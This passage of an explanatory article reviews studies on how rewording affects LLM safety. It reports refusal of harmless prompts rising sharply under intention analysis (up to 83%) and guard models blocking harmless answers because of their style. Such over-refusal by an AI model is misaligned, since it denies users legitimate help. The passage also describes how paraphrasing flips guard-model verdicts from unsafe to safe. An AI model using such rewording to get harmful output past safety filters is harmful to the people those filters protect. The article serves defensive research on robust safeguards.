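A guard model that checks responses can also be sensitive to wording. In one example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 out of 1, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", only 0.41, below the 0.5 needed to count as safe.

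To measure this, they had a language model paraphrase responses and recorded how often at least one paraphrase changed the guard's label. They calculated this flip rate separately for responses the guard had originally scored as confidently unsafe (0.25 or less), ambiguous, or confidently safe (0.75 or more). The averages in the table weight the three groups equally.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Confidently safe | Average of three groups | Average after training |
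|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 0.80% | 50.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 0.25% | 44.5% | 24.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 0.77% | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 0.06% | 27.9% | 9.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 0.49% | 35.0% | 6.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 0.58% | 29.8% | 15.7% |

Before training, paraphrasing a response that had been confidently labeled unsafe often changed its label to "safe", which is the more dangerous error. The reverse almost never happened. The exact rates for unsafe responses are uncertain because these groups were probably small, as round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest.

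Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. The researchers used a 4B model to filter them, and on a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met their threshold for similarity. Accepting only its most confident judgments raised this to about 92%, but the filter then missed over 90% of the true paraphrases. In one example, "Don't let anyone in" scored 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" scored 0.90. The second allows authorized people in, so a difference in score isn't obviously wrong.

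The repair needs no human labels. For each set of n paraphrases, training moves every score pᵢ toward a common target p̂ by minimizing

L = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|

The choice of target matters for the same reason as with the symmetric penalty. Suppose five paraphrases get safety scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90. Training the guard toward their average, 0.39, would teach it to rate the three lowest-scoring versions as safer than before. In the experiments, averaging almost eliminated flips by pushing scores toward "safe", but accuracy fell.

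Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target according to how the scores are distributed. If a few scores are unusually high, as in this example, the target is the 25th percentile, or 0.15. If a few are unusually low, it is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th.

With this target, the average flip rate fell by 45% to 81%, depending on the model. Accuracy on a separate safety benchmark rose by 1 to 3 percentage points for five of the six models and barely changed for the sixth. A more consistent model can still be inaccurate, as ShieldGemma 9B labeled only 49.1% of that benchmark correctly even after training.

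The researchers also tested styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. After training, all six models switched fewer responses from confidently unsafe to safe when the style changed. But three models switched more responses from confidently safe to unsafe, with the rate in Granite Guardian 8B rising from 18.9% to 26.9%. In a product, the filter would block these harmless answers because of their style.

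Because the study paraphrased only responses, it doesn't show whether the same training would help a guard model that screens users' prompts.

### Rewriting the prompt before deciding

Developers who can't retrain a model can change its input instead, most simply by paraphrasing or back-translating each prompt before the model responds. This can disrupt attacks that depend on an exact string of characters, but it should do little against ordinary rewordings because it only replaces one wording with another. Back-translation barely changed the average refusal rate in the study by Zhou and colleagues, so it would have offered those models little protection.

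*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) describes a defense that works backward from a model's response to a possible prompt. It calls this "backtranslation", although no second language is involved. The model first answers the user's prompt. A second model then receives only that answer and generates a prompt that could have led to it. The first model is given this new prompt, and if it refuses, the user gets a refusal instead of the original answer.

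Suppose someone asks for a soup recipe through a story about a medieval cook. The answer is a recipe, so the prompt guessed from it might be "How do I make tomato soup?" The model then decides whether to refuse based on this plain question. If a similar story contained a harmful request, the guessed prompt would also state that request more plainly, and the model is more likely to refuse it in that form. The method still depends on how the guess is worded, and it adds two model calls to each answered request.

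Later tests of a related idea show a serious drawback. Wu and colleagues compared their training with "intention analysis", which instructs a model to identify the underlying request before answering. They did not test paraphrasing or the 2024 method.

| Model | Refusal of altered harmful requests, without → with | Refusal of harmless prompts, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.1% → 43.2% | 25.7% → 64.1% |
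| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.5% → 60.6% | 30.9% → 83.0% |

For both models, refusal rose more on the harmless prompts than on the harmful ones, and MMLU scores fell by about 2 points. A simpler reminder to behave safely barely changed Qwen's refusal of altered harmful requests (22.7%) and lowered its MMLU score by 3.5 points.

### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends first on whether a model reliably refuses plainly worded harmful requests. If it does, consistency training, which teaches the model to respond the same way to other wordings, is a good option because the refusals are correct targets. If it doesn't, the model needs better safety training first, because its responses to the plain wording aren't reliable targets.

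A developer who is only adapting a model to a particular format or style can start with safety examples that match it. Fifty of them take little work to produce. Ordinary safety examples may be enough if the data already mixes many styles.

If over-refusal is the main concern, the training data should include harmless requests in the same forms as the harmful ones, and the training objective should specify which group the model should answer. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that neither measure is enough alone. A developer without access to a model's weights can use a guard model or process the prompt, but should first check how many ordinary requests the added step blocks.

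The final test of any remedy should use kinds of rewording absent from training. Testing on new examples of a familiar framing would show only that the model has learned that framing. The main experiments in these studies don't measure how often plain paraphrases or back-translations of a prompt change a refusal before and after training. A developer could use the prompts released by Zhou and colleagues to do this, comparing the newly unsafe share for harmful requests and the newly refused share for harmless ones before and after training. The developer could repeat the training several times to separate the effect of the remedy from chance.
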